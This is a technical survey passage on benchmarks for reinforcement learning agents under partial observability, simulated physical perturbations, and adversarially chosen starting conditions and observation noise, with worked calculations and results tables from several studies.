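Tao and colleagues designed the POBAX (Partially Observable Benchmarks in JAX) suite around two criteria. The first is coverage, meaning that the tasks should hide the state in varied ways. The second is memory improvability, meaning that an agent with more information about the state scores higher on a task than one with less, when other factors are roughly equal. The gap between their scores is how much memory could improve performance.

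They found that popular tests often lack such a gap. In simulated robot tasks, networks with memory that received only some of the readings often did better than memoryless networks that received all of them. This happened, for example, when the networks with memory received only the positions of the Ant and Walker robots. The memoryless networks had all the information, so something other than visibility must have limited them.

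The settings of the learning algorithm also mattered. In a grid maze, agents trained on 256 parallel copies of the environment generally did better than those trained on 64, for the same total number of steps. Wider networks improved scores on Walker, with diminishing returns. An experimenter who gave a new memory design a wider network could mistake the effect of width for better memory. POBAX therefore fixes such general settings for each task.

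The suite contains eleven tasks:

| Task | What the agent observes | Additional information for the reference |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze | The cue, only in the first cell | The cue throughout |
| RockSample, two sizes | Its position and any new rock reading | The latest reading for every rock |
| Battleship | Whether the last shot hit | All past shots and results |
| Walker and HalfCheetah | Velocities only | All readings |
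| Two grid mazes | Six cells in front of it | The whole map |
| Ant and HalfCheetah from images | A single picture | Joint positions and velocities |
| Crafter, a survival game | A picture without the inventory | The inventory |

These tasks represent five of the eight common forms of partial observability listed by Tao and colleagues. They leave hidden opponents to benchmarks with several agents, and they exclude tests of pure memorisation, such as repeating a shuffled deck backwards. They also consider simple additive noise a weak test because memoryless agents do well in noisy pole balancing.

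The experiments compared three ways to add memory to PPO. The first uses a GRU. The second adds a training penalty, the λ-discrepancy, when two estimates of future reward disagree in a way that suggests the memory is missing something. The third uses Transformer-XL, which looks back over stored information from earlier steps. Each algorithm was tuned and then run with 30 random seeds.

All three scored above the memoryless agent and below the reference. The paper presents these scores only as learning curves, so it doesn't show exactly how much memory narrowed each gap. The researchers left out a third maze because it was too hard for all the algorithms.

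The reference for Battleship is the computed average score of a strategy that makes the best use of past shots, which is close to the ideal reference. Most other references are trained agents. In the image tasks, the reference agent receives joint readings instead of pictures, so the gap between its score and that of the agent being tested reflects the difficulty of learning to interpret pictures as well as the missing velocities. A better image-processing network might close part of that gap even without memory of earlier images.

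### Visible and hidden versions of the same game

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, reduce this problem by giving the agent images of the same size and format whether the game is fully or partially visible. Each of their ten games has both versions, with the same rules. In the fully visible Battleship, for instance, markers show all past hits and misses, while the partially visible version shows only the marker under the cursor. They designed the games so that an agent with perfect memory could recover what it needs from its observations, which makes the best achievable return the same in both versions. A lower score in the partially visible version therefore means that the agent failed to recover the state.

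They define two measures. J is the average return, f a memory network, π a policy, M the visible game and P its hidden twin:

Observability Gap = J(f, π, M) − J(f, π, P)

Memory Bias = J(f, π, M) − J(π, M)

The gap is what the agent loses when the game hides part of the state. The bias is what adding the memory network changes in the visible game, where memory is unnecessary. Rearranging the definitions gives

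J(f, π, P) = J(π, M) + Memory Bias − Observability Gap

so two memory networks can reach the same score in the hidden game for different reasons. Averaged over all games, the networks GDN and MinGRU had almost identical scores of 0.469 and 0.471. GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller, but its bias was 0.091 more negative. It seems to have recovered the hidden state better while making the games harder to learn.

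Each game has three difficulty levels. In CartPole, Wang and colleagues report these returns for an agent without memory and two with it:

| Agent and version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, visible | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| No memory, hidden | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| MinGRU, visible | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| MinGRU, hidden | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| LRU, visible | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
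| LRU, hidden | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Without memory, the score gap between the visible and hidden versions grows from 0.13 to 0.64. With MinGRU it grows from 0.11 to 0.34, and with LRU, another recurrent network, it stays at or below 0.02. The memoryless agent's scores barely change in the visible version, so the harder game alone does not explain its much lower scores in the hidden one. But the levels change the game's difficulty and not just its visibility, so the table does not measure how performance depends on the amount hidden. To measure that, a tester would have to keep the game fixed, vary one control, as with q at the junction, and compare the agent with a reference at every step.

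In easy Battleship, the memoryless agent fell from 0.70 to 0.20, while LRU fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. Memory can therefore help a great deal in a game where Morad and colleagues saw no benefit from it. Tao and colleagues attribute the earlier result to that study's settings, but the versions of the game also differ. In POBAX, the simulator blocks repeated shots, so even a memoryless agent can't waste them, while in the other two suites a repeated shot loses points.

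LRU recovered less in easy Skittles, a game with flickering obstacles. Its score fell from 0.83 in the visible version to 0.52 in the hidden version, where the memoryless agent scored 0.41. The two versions have the same best achievable return, so the designers' argument implies that a better learner could avoid most of that loss.

### When seeing more does not help

A small gap can also mean that an agent plays badly in both versions. In easy Tetris, LRU scored −0.99 with or without hidden information, while the memoryless agent scored −0.23 in both versions. In Autoencode, a card-recall game, both agents scored about 0.26 even when they could see the cards, so hiding the cards could not reveal much about memory.

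An agent sometimes does better when it sees less. In hard Battleship, LRU scored 0.60 in the hidden version and 0.47 in the visible one. Extra information cannot lower the best possible return, because a policy could ignore it, so the visible agent must have learned poorly. Barfuss and Mann report that partial observability can help agents learn better outcomes faster, for example when harvesting a renewable resource. The return of a trained agent with full information is therefore only an estimate of the best possible return, and a calculated optimum is safer wherever the task is small enough.

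The size of the memory network affects both measures. In Battleship and Minesweeper, enlarging the stored summary tended to reduce the gap, but adding too many memory layers made the bias worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger summaries keep different histories distinct, but that deeper networks are harder to train.

Memory can also preserve mistakes. In a fully visible game, the current picture is enough to predict future reward, but Wang and colleagues found that pictures from the first two thirds of an episode still considerably influenced their agents' predictions. They then added noise to a single picture in recorded runs. In CartPole, this could still change LRU's choice of action 50 or even 100 steps later. The noise would have affected a memoryless policy only until the next clean picture.

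To check whether the damage came from the layers that process images, the researchers also shuffled the order of the first few images in an episode without altering the images themselves. The agents' later action values still changed, including those of a transformer in CartPole.

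## Graded perturbations in physics simulators

A policy can fail even when its goal is clear and its observations include everything it needs. For example, a motor may be weaker than in training, or a sensor reading may arrive a fraction of a second late. In a physics simulator, the tester can introduce such faults in measured amounts and increase them until the score falls.

### Six ways to disturb one control step

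Hopper is a one-legged robot simulated in MuJoCo. Its policy receives 11 readings and sends commands to three motors. The engine advances in substeps of 2 milliseconds, and each command lasts for four of them, so one control step takes 8 milliseconds. RobustRLlib, the library built by Chen and colleagues, lets a tester interfere with a step like this in six ways:

1. Scene. The tester changes the lighting or blurs the camera, which affects only what the policy observes, or moves the goal, which also affects the reward.
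2. Observation. The policy receives õₜ, drawn from O(· | sₜ), instead of the true state sₜ, and selects its action aₜ from π(· | õₜ).
3. Action. The simulator executes ãₜ, drawn from A(· | sₜ, aₜ), instead of aₜ.
4. Dynamics. The next state sₜ₊₁ comes from P_θ(· | sₜ, ãₜ), where θ stands for physical conditions such as gravity, friction and motor strength.
5. Reward. The learner receives r̃ₜ, drawn from R(· | sₜ, ãₜ, sₜ₊₁), instead of the true reward.
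6. Latency. The policy receives an old observation, the motors execute an old command (ãₜ = aₜ₋δ for a delay of δ steps), or a command lasts longer than it should.

RobustRLlib stores past sensor readings with their times and interpolates between them, so a sensor delay can include a fraction of a control step. For a delay of 4 milliseconds, which is half a control step, the policy receives the average of the current and previous readings. RobustRLlib delays commands with a queue instead, so their delay is always a whole number of steps.

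### Why the size alone is not enough

Two disturbances of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. Chen and colleagues therefore specify each disturbance by where it enters, which quantity it alters, how the program computes it, its magnitude, how often the program redraws it, an optional schedule and a random seed.

Random errors in a motor command add up faster if the program holds one error for a whole episode than if it draws a new one at every step. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum after 100 steps is typically 0.1 × 100 = 10 when one error is held, but only 0.1 × √100 = 1 when the error is redrawn at every step, because the new errors partly cancel. RobustRLlib redraws signal noise at every step, holds a sensor's bias for an episode, and selects random physical parameters at each reset.

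The severity of a perturbation can stay constant or follow a schedule that changes it over time. One Hopper setting keeps the motors at 80% of normal strength throughout an episode. Another lowers their strength steadily from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps, and a third cycles it between 80% and 120%. All three reach 80%, but their average strengths over 1,000 steps are 80%, 90% and 100%, respectively.

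Reusing the seed gives every policy the same random draws, which makes comparisons more precise. If two policies' scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of 0.8 when they share seeds, the difference between the scores has a variance of 2σ²(1 − 0.8) = 0.4σ². With independent seeds, the variance would be 2σ², five times as large. The benefit shrinks if the policies soon take the robot into different situations, where the same push has different effects.

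When a tester stacks several disturbances, the order matters. Suppose a policy sends a motor a command of 1.3, the motor accepts at most 1, and the noise is −0.2. If the noise comes first, the command drops to 1.1, the motor's limit cuts it to 1, and the noise has no effect. If the limit comes first, the motor receives 0.8. RobustRLlib has settings for both orders. It also gives each disturbance its own stream of random numbers, so adding a random delay to a test doesn't alter the sequence of sensor noise.

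### Learning among faults

Earlier suites established much of this design. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators, including delays, unreliable sensors and safety limits. The paper's Real-World RL suite adds adjustable versions of most of these obstacles to simulated tasks such as swinging up a pole or making a humanoid walk.

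The suite can change a physical parameter from one episode to the next according to eight schedules:

- The value stays constant, or the program draws it afresh from a uniform range.
- It follows a random walk.
- It drifts upward or downward until it reaches a limit and stays there.
- It drifts upward or downward and jumps back to the other end on reaching the limit.
- It drifts back and forth between the two limits.

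A parameter that drifts and then jumps back simulates equipment that wears out until someone replaces it. Because the drift is gradual, an agent that is still learning has a chance to adapt.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes on each of four tasks, with five seeds. In most of their experiments, the disturbance was present throughout training and the score came from the last 100 training episodes, so a low score meant the agent had failed to learn under the disturbance. In one experiment, they instead trained D4PG policies under normal conditions and then changed the physics, which made many of the policies fail completely.

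Scores fell as the researchers delayed actions or observations by up to 20 steps. Delaying the reward did much less harm, and on most tasks the drop became significant only near 100 steps. An agent can still learn which action earned a late reward, and the delay no longer matters once training ends. Late observations leave the policy without current information even after training.

For faulty sensors, the suite sets the probability that a reading fails and how long the failure lasts. A stuck sensor repeats its last value, while a dropped one sends zero. At low perturbation levels, stuck sensors did less harm than dropped ones, probably because the last value is usually close to the true one.

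If a reading fails with probability p per step, stays faulty for n steps and has to recover before it can fail again, it is faulty for a share np / (np + 1 − p) of the time. This share is 1% at the suite's easy setting (p = 0.01, n = 1), 21% at the medium one (p = 0.05, n = 5) and 53% at the hard one (p = 0.1, n = 10). The effect also depends on the number of readings, because each can fail independently. At the easy setting, at least one reading is faulty in about 5% of steps for the pole task, which has 5 readings, and in 54% of steps for the four-legged robot, which has 78.

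RRLS, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite of Zouitine and colleagues (2024), focused on changed physics. Gu and colleagues describe it as six continuous control tasks in MuJoCo and cite it for scoring a policy by its average and worst results across changed environments. Such tests give each physical parameter a range, and the ranges together form a box of possible environments. Testing every combination of ten values for each of three parameters takes 1,000 runs. As with larger ambiguity sets, enlarging the box can't improve the worst result, but it can raise or lower the average.

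### Noise that hurts and noise that helps

Gu and colleagues widened the choice of tasks and disturbances in Robust-Gymnasium. The benchmark has over 60 tasks in eleven families, covering robot hands, a kitchen, humanoids and teams of agents, among others. A tester chooses a task, where the disturbance enters, and when and how often it acts.

Their basic experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and the PPO algorithm. They added Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the actions. Scores in this experiment fell faster when the agent had trained without noise. With only two non-zero noise levels, the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not the level at which performance begins to collapse.

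The frequency of a disturbance matters as well as its size. In a test with Ant, a four-legged robot, disturbing the observations every 50 steps lowered PPO's reward more than disturbing them every 100 steps. When several agents controlled one robot, disturbing only some of them harmed performance less than disturbing all of them.

Gu and colleagues used a simulated walker to test two safe-learning algorithms, which try to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost within limits. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 to either the actions or the cost that the agent observed. One algorithm, CRPO, quickly got worse, while the other, PCRPO, did better with the noise than without it.

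Action noise can't improve the best possible result, because an agent in a noise-free environment could add the same noise to its own actions. If PCRPO did better with noise, it must have learned poorly without it. Perhaps the noise made it try actions it would otherwise have missed. But when Gu and colleagues instead added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the walker's observations, rewards fell for both algorithms. The indoor-training effect, where training without noise produced the better agent for a noisy game, is another reason not to treat noise as a general aid to learning.

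### Fourteen robust algorithms on one grid

Researchers usually choose their own tasks and disturbances when they test a robust algorithm, which makes methods hard to compare. Chen and colleagues tested many algorithms on a shared set of tasks and disturbances. The RobustRLlib library contains 23 algorithms. The standard-control experiments cover 273 perturbation configurations: 220 in the main comparison, 44 in tests of individual disturbances and 9 in tests that include combinations.

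The main comparison covered 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms. Some of the robust algorithms train against an adversary, some randomise the physics, and others learn a model of the environment and prepare for unfavourable versions of it. Some of the 20 algorithms learn online, by acting in the simulator, and others offline, from a fixed set of about a million recorded steps. The researchers trained each algorithm with five seeds and then froze the policies. They ran each policy for 20 episodes per condition, using the same evaluation seed for all of them.

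The grid has four levels of severity. For the walking and running robots, the levels are regular, but for other tasks they are less so:

| Task and setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, gravity | 10% weaker or stronger | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Car racing, road friction | ×0.9, ×1.1 | ×1.2 | ×0.8 | ×0.6, ×0.7 |
| Online point maze, motor strength | ×0.8 | ×1.2 | ×1.4 | ×0.6 |
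| Reaching arm, motor strength | ×0.4 | ×0.2 | ×0.1 | ×2 |

Both groups' scores fell as severity increased. The robust group led by 10.3 points of normalised score at the mildest level (level 1) and by 5.1 at the severest (level 4). Its lead could still have grown as a percentage of the standard group's score. For example, if the standard algorithms had averaged 50 points at level 1 and 20 at level 4, the lead would have grown from 21% to 26%.

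This lead also overstates what the defences contribute, because the two groups use different underlying learning algorithms. Chen and colleagues separated the effect of the defences from that of the algorithms by comparing each robust method with the standard algorithm it extends, where the study included that algorithm.

| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base | Gain over the standard average | Methods with a matched base |
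|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 | 3 |
| Online, changes the environment | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 | 1 |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 | 1 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 | 3 |

The brackets give 95% intervals. The methods that generate possible futures beat the standard average by 9.8 points, but all three build on IQL, an offline algorithm that does well by itself. Their gain over IQL is 2.5 points, and the interval includes zero. The online methods have clearer gains, but two of them, ATLA and ATLA-SA, trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO, the algorithm they build on, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it too. Some of the gain for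 these two methods may therefore come from longer training.

The 220 configurations also cover a limited range of disturbances. Of these, 212 change the physics, such as gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction or wind. The other eight distort the actions in a maze. None adds sensor noise or delay, so the 10.3-point lead mainly reflects resistance to changed physics.

### Does a defence work where it should?

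Chen and colleagues compared kinds of disturbance by testing online and offline algorithms on Hopper under the same 22 settings, which covered observations, actions, physics, delays and rewards. Reward noise matters only during learning, so they added it during training and tested under normal conditions.

Among the online methods, DR-SAC, which trains the standard SAC algorithm with randomised physical parameters, did best under changed physics, the disturbance it was designed for. It also did best under delayed actions, which its training did not include. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that distorts its observations, did best under disturbed observations and disturbed actions. Among the offline methods, the best performer varied with the source of disturbance.

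Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method claims to target does not reliably predict its strengths. For the two online leaders, the claimed target was correct but incomplete. Their rivals RARL and the simpler ATLA also target changed physics and observations, respectively, but neither came first, so the methods' descriptions alone would not have shown which to choose.

The experiment does not show the reason for these extra strengths. ATLA-SA has a memory of 100 steps, which may help it recognise any persistent fault, and plain ATLA has none. Giving ordinary PPO the same memory and number of training steps would show how much of the advantage comes from the adversary. The results also come almost entirely from one robot, and the ranking might differ on a robot that falls over less easily.

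### Several faults at once

Real machines can have a noisy sensor, a slow motor and a worn joint at the same time. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined mild versions of their disturbances. Each had left the agents close to their best performance when applied alone. The table gives D4PG's average returns.

| Task | Undisturbed | Easy combination | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
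| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

The easy combination contains nine active disturbances, so the return could fall sharply even if they did not make each other worse. The two-legged walker kept 52% of its return, which is what would remain if each disturbance independently removed 7% of the remaining return (0.93⁹ ≈ 0.52). The humanoid kept 11%, which would require each disturbance to remove 22%.

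Some of the faults reinforce each other. For example, the easy combination delays observations by 3 steps and actions by another 3, so the robot responds to events 6 steps late. This equals the medium setting for a single delay.

The humanoid's easy setting may also be harder than its name suggests. The researchers list a normal joint damping of 0.1, but at this level they draw values between 0.6 and 0.8, at least six times the normal value. Even the widest range they list, from 0.1 to 1.2, includes the normal value. Readers therefore can't use the table to separate the effect of combining faults from the effect of much higher damping.

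Chen and colleagues built their combinations from ranges used in two earlier robot projects. For Hopper, they varied friction, body mass and motor strength, pushed the torso, added noise to the motors and delayed actions by one or two steps. For Pusher, a robot arm that moves an object to a target, they varied the physics and the length of each control step, added sensor noise and moved the target by 25 centimetres.

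The tests covered the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, which trains a policy to act similarly in neighbouring states. With all disturbances active, both methods fell below half of their nominal scores on both tasks, a larger drop than any single disturbance caused. Changed physics lowered scores the most in both cases. On Hopper, delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds, since a late correction can make a balancing robot fall. On Pusher, moving the target reduced the score by about a quarter.

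The ranking of physics as the worst disturbance depends heavily on the ranges used. On Pusher, the mass of the arm's parts varied from 0.03 to 32 times normal, a factor of about 1,000, and joint damping varied by a factor of 90,000. The sensor noise was only an eighth of each reading's usual spread. "Physics" also covered four quantities changed together, while the sensor noise was a single disturbance. With ranges from a different pair of source projects, sensing could have ranked as the worst.

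### A perfect score with every limit broken

A policy can appear robust because its score does not count damage. Chen and colleagues tested five algorithms on a robot arm that opens a drawer, and counted an episode as a success if the drawer opened more than 30 centimetres. They also measured a cost that rises when the arm's joints go beyond set limits, with a budget of 20 per episode.

The 14 disturbed conditions lay outside the range used for randomised training. For example, robot friction ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 in training, but the test used 0.4 and 1.8. The researchers changed one factor at a time and used three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition.

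| Policy | Drawer opened | Episodes within the cost budget |
|---|---|---|
| DR-PPO, trained with randomised physics | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR-PPO, also trained to limit the cost | 99.6% | 84% |

The two policies are equally robust by the usual measure, and only the second column shows that DR-PPO exceeded the budget in every episode. Its training did not include the safety cost, so nothing discouraged it from straining its joints. This resembles the gridworld with a hidden score for where the agent leaves a box. Determining whether the altered friction or mass contributed requires the same count under normal conditions. If the policy exceeds the budget there too, the problem is the training objective rather than a lack of robustness.

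On a second task, walking with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, the researchers measured return under changed physics and survival under delayed actions. The two policies with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed actions. The survival measure revealed a weakness to a different disturbance, unlike the additional measure on the drawer task, which revealed something missing from the score.

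### Why blur was worse than gravity

Researchers can apply the same disturbances to vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one such policy, π0.5, on recorded demonstrations of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse. They then varied eight factors, each on its own scale of severity.

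The policy kept 0.95 of its normal score under the largest change in gravity, but only 0.33 under the strongest blur. The size of the change in the image did not explain this loss, because the strongest blur altered the camera images by only 13%, while the largest change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and barely lowered the score. Blur removes the fine edges that help locate a small battery, but a brighter image may still contain them.

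The score in this experiment measures how closely the robot's joints followed the recorded demonstration, not whether the robot inserted the battery. A robot could track the movement closely and still miss the slot by a few millimetres, or take a different route and succeed. The retention of 0.95 therefore shows that gravity barely changed the movement, but not that the robot could still insert the battery.

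### Can unlike severities be compared?

This policy is more sensitive to the strongest blur that the researchers used than to their strongest change in gravity. This doesn't establish that it is more sensitive to blur than to gravity in general, because blur is measured in pixels and gravity as a multiple of normal, and physics gives no way to convert between these units.

Even for a single quantity, equal increases and decreases can disturb an agent by different amounts. RobustRLlib puts motor strengths of 0.6 and 1.4 at the same level for Hopper. With motors 1.4 times as strong, an ideal policy could divide its commands by 1.4 and move the robot as before. With motors at 0.6, it can't reproduce any movement that needs more than 60% of the original maximum force. Both changes test whether the policy can adapt, but weakening the motors may also lower the best possible score.

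Ranking strengths by their ratio to normal gives yet another order. A strength of 0.6 is proportionally further from normal than 1.4, because normal is 1.67 times 0.6, while 1.4 is only 1.4 times normal. RobustRLlib's random sampling can account for these ratios by drawing multipliers on a logarithmic scale, but the levels in the main grid mostly use ordinary distances. For the reaching arm, even the ordinary distances do not increase steadily. A strength of 0.1 is at level 3 and a strength of 2 is at level 4, although the first reduces the force to a tenth and the second only doubles it.

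Testers can partly correct for differences between types of noise by matching their standard deviations. Chen and colleagues compared Gaussian reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to uniform noise between −0.866 and 0.866, which has the same standard deviation because a uniform range of ±c has a standard deviation of c/√3. When readings have different units, testers can scale the noise to each reading's usual variation. If a joint angle typically varies by 0.2 and its speed by 5, noise of 0.1 on both is half the angle's usual variation but a fiftieth of the speed's. Noise scaled to 10% would be 0.02 for the angle and 0.5 for the speed. Even then, a small error in the angle may matter more for balance than a large one in the speed.

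Measurements on a real robot provide a more practical scale. Logs from the two-armed robot showed an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians, and Chen and colleagues placed both at level 2 of their scales. A tester can then say that the policy lost more to the robot's actual delay than to its actual noise. The comparison holds only for that robot and for factors that someone has measured, which excludes blur because motor logs don't show how much is usual.

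Severity can also be defined by distance from training, as in the G1 tests. Of the 31 G1 conditions, 2 were nominal, 6 lay inside a reference range of randomised training, 18 lay on its boundary and 5 lay beyond it. This separates familiar conditions from new ones, but the classification depends on which training range serves as the reference. A related problem affects the main grid, because DR-SAC trained on the walking and running robots with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. Those limits are exactly the level 1 values, so DR-SAC had already trained on the mildest test conditions, while most of its competitors had not.

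A tester could also adjust the scales until every disturbance, including blur and gravity, lowers one reference policy's score by the same amount, say 20%. The reference would then appear equally sensitive to everything by construction, and choosing a different reference could change which disturbance looked mild. Calculating the drop in the best possible policy's score instead would avoid this, but nobody knows what that policy is for a walking robot.

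### How ranges and averages decide the winner

The choice of range can reverse a ranking without any change in the policies. The following scores are made up:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Mean of levels 1–2 | Mean of all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 | 45 | 20 | 87.5 | 60 |
| B | 78 | 75 | 67 | 56 | 76.5 | 69 |

Policy A scores 11 points higher than policy B if the test stops at level 2, but B scores 9 points higher if it continues to level 4. A is the better choice for a robot that will rarely face faults beyond level 2, and B for one that often will. An unweighted mean treats severe faults as if they were as common as mild ones, so a weighted mean is more useful if the tester knows how often each level occurs in use. A worst-case score favours B on the full range but leaves out the results from the first three levels.

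Chen and colleagues average scores over the configurations of each factor, then over the factors in each task, and then over the tasks with equal weight. This prevents a task with many settings from dominating the overall score. But three of the six online tasks involve walking or running robots, so these tasks contribute half of the overall score, while the reaching arm, the maze and the racing car contribute a sixth each.

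The weight given to each task can change which algorithm ranks first. Suppose one algorithm scores 80 on each of the three walking or running tasks and 40 on each of the other three, while another scores 50 and 65. If each task counts equally, the first wins 60 to 57.5. If each of the four task families counts equally, with walking and running as one family, the second wins 61.25 to 50. The actual results follow a similar pattern. Algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally did better on the walking and running robots, while those that learn from recent attempts, such as PPO, did better in the maze and the car race.

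The scale for each task also affects how much that task counts in the overall ranking, though less visibly. RobustRLlib assigns a score of 100 to a reference return, which it chooses differently across tasks. The reference is an expert's score for Hopper, the threshold at which the task counts as solved for the racing car, and the nominal score of an agent trained with IQL for the lunar lander. Replacing the lander's reference with the score of a much better agent would shrink every difference between algorithms on that task and reduce its influence on the overall ranking. Readers can use the published task scores to try other weights and check whether the same algorithm still comes first.

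## Disturbances chosen to cause failure or introduced during an episode

Chen and colleagues ran 20 episodes per condition, which gives a reasonable average, but a policy that falls once in 100 episodes has an 82% chance of completing 20 without a fall. Rare failures also barely affect the average. If a fall lowers an episode's score by 1,000 points, one fall in 100 episodes lowers the mean by 10 points, and one in 100,000 lowers it by 0.01. To find such failures in a reasonable time, a tester has to search for them.

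### Searching for rare falls

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) consider a carmaker for whom one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Random testing would have to cover at least that distance to show that the car is worth deploying, and about 300 million miles without a crash to show it with 95% confidence.

They studied the same problem in two simulators. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid robot standing and failed if the robot fell. In the median case, the humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester who draws starting poses at random needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the 300,000 episodes used for training.

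Their search uses failures from earlier in training:

1. While the agent trains, the program records each starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. A network learns to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage. Early versions of the agent fail often, so the network has plenty of examples.
3. The program draws a batch of starting conditions from the ordinary distribution and runs the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk.
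4. It repeats this with new batches until the agent fails.

Across five agents, the search took a median of 5 episodes to find a crash in the driving task, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and 33 episodes to find a fall in the standing task, compared with 110,000. Rerunning the poses that had caused falls in training took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall, so the network's ability to generalise beyond the recorded cases accounted for much of the gain.

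The method assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situations as its earlier versions. If late training introduces a new weakness, the network has no examples of it and may direct the search elsewhere.

Because the search favours dangerous poses, its episodes end in a fall much more often than episodes in ordinary use. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting the results. For example, if one starting pose in 1,000 is awkward, and the robot falls from 4% of the awkward poses but only one in a million of the rest, random testing produces a fall about once in 24,000 episodes. The program instead keeps each randomly drawn pose with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. If the predictions are right, awkward poses make up one in six tests, and a fall occurs about once in 150 episodes. Awkward poses are then 167 times as common as in ordinary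 use, so each fall from an awkward pose counts as 1/167 of a fall.

This estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as the program never excludes a pose that can cause a fall. But poor predictions make it erratic. If the network rates a dangerous pose as safe, the estimate will usually be too low, but far too high on the rare occasions when the program tests that pose and the robot falls.

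### The worst reading within a limit

Uesato and colleagues choose only how an episode begins, but an adversary can also interfere at every step. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models such an adversary with a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each true state s, the set B(s) contains the readings that the adversary may show the agent instead. Often these are all the readings in which each component is within ε of its true value. At each step, the adversary selects a false reading ŝ from B(s), and the agent draws an action a from π(a | ŝ).

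The false reading changes only what the robot observes, not where it is. The adversary in a robust Markov decision process changes the dynamics instead.

For a policy that no longer changes, the worst-case value of each state satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly gives the correct values, so in a small grid world a tester can calculate the worst case exactly.

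Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to prove that this can fail with such an adversary. The policy that is best without interference receives no reward once the adversary switches the readings, because it then takes the wrong action in every state. A policy that acts at random, regardless of the readings, still receives some reward. They also show that there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, since improving the worst case from one can make it worse from another.

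They do prove a limit on the damage. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any reading in B(s). This distance is the biggest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of actions. If no single reward exceeds Rmax in size, the adversary can reduce the value of any state by at most

2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] × Rmax × D

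With γ = 0.99, the bound is 19,802 × Rmax × D. But discounted returns always lie between −100 Rmax and 100 Rmax, so no policy can lose more than 200 Rmax, and the bound is informative only if D is below about 1%. It is more useful as a reason to penalise policies during training for acting differently on neighbouring readings, as Zhang and colleagues do in their algorithm SA-PPO.

### Same limit, different damage

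Simulated robots have far too many states to calculate the worst case, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, train the adversary instead. They freeze the policy and treat it as part of the environment, which turns the attack into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the error it adds to the readings, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The program clips every error to the limit ε. Training the adversary requires running the policy many times, but not access to its inner workings.

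They compared this adversary with uniform random noise under the same limit. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes for policies trained with standard PPO.

| Robot | Limit ε | Undisturbed | Random noise | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |

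Random noise lowered the Ant policy's score by about 7%, but the same policy walked in the wrong direction under the learned adversary. A tester who used only noise might have called the policy robust.

A rough calculation shows why an adversary can do much more harm than random noise within the same limit. Ant's policy receives 111 readings. Suppose each reading affects the action equally and the effects add up. An adversary can shift every reading by ε in the harmful direction, for a total effect of 111ε. Uniform noise between −ε and ε shifts some readings in the harmful direction and others in the opposite one, so its total effect is typically √111 × ε/√3, or about 6ε. The adversary's effect is about 18 times as large. An adversary can also keep pushing in the same direction for many steps, which increases the difference.

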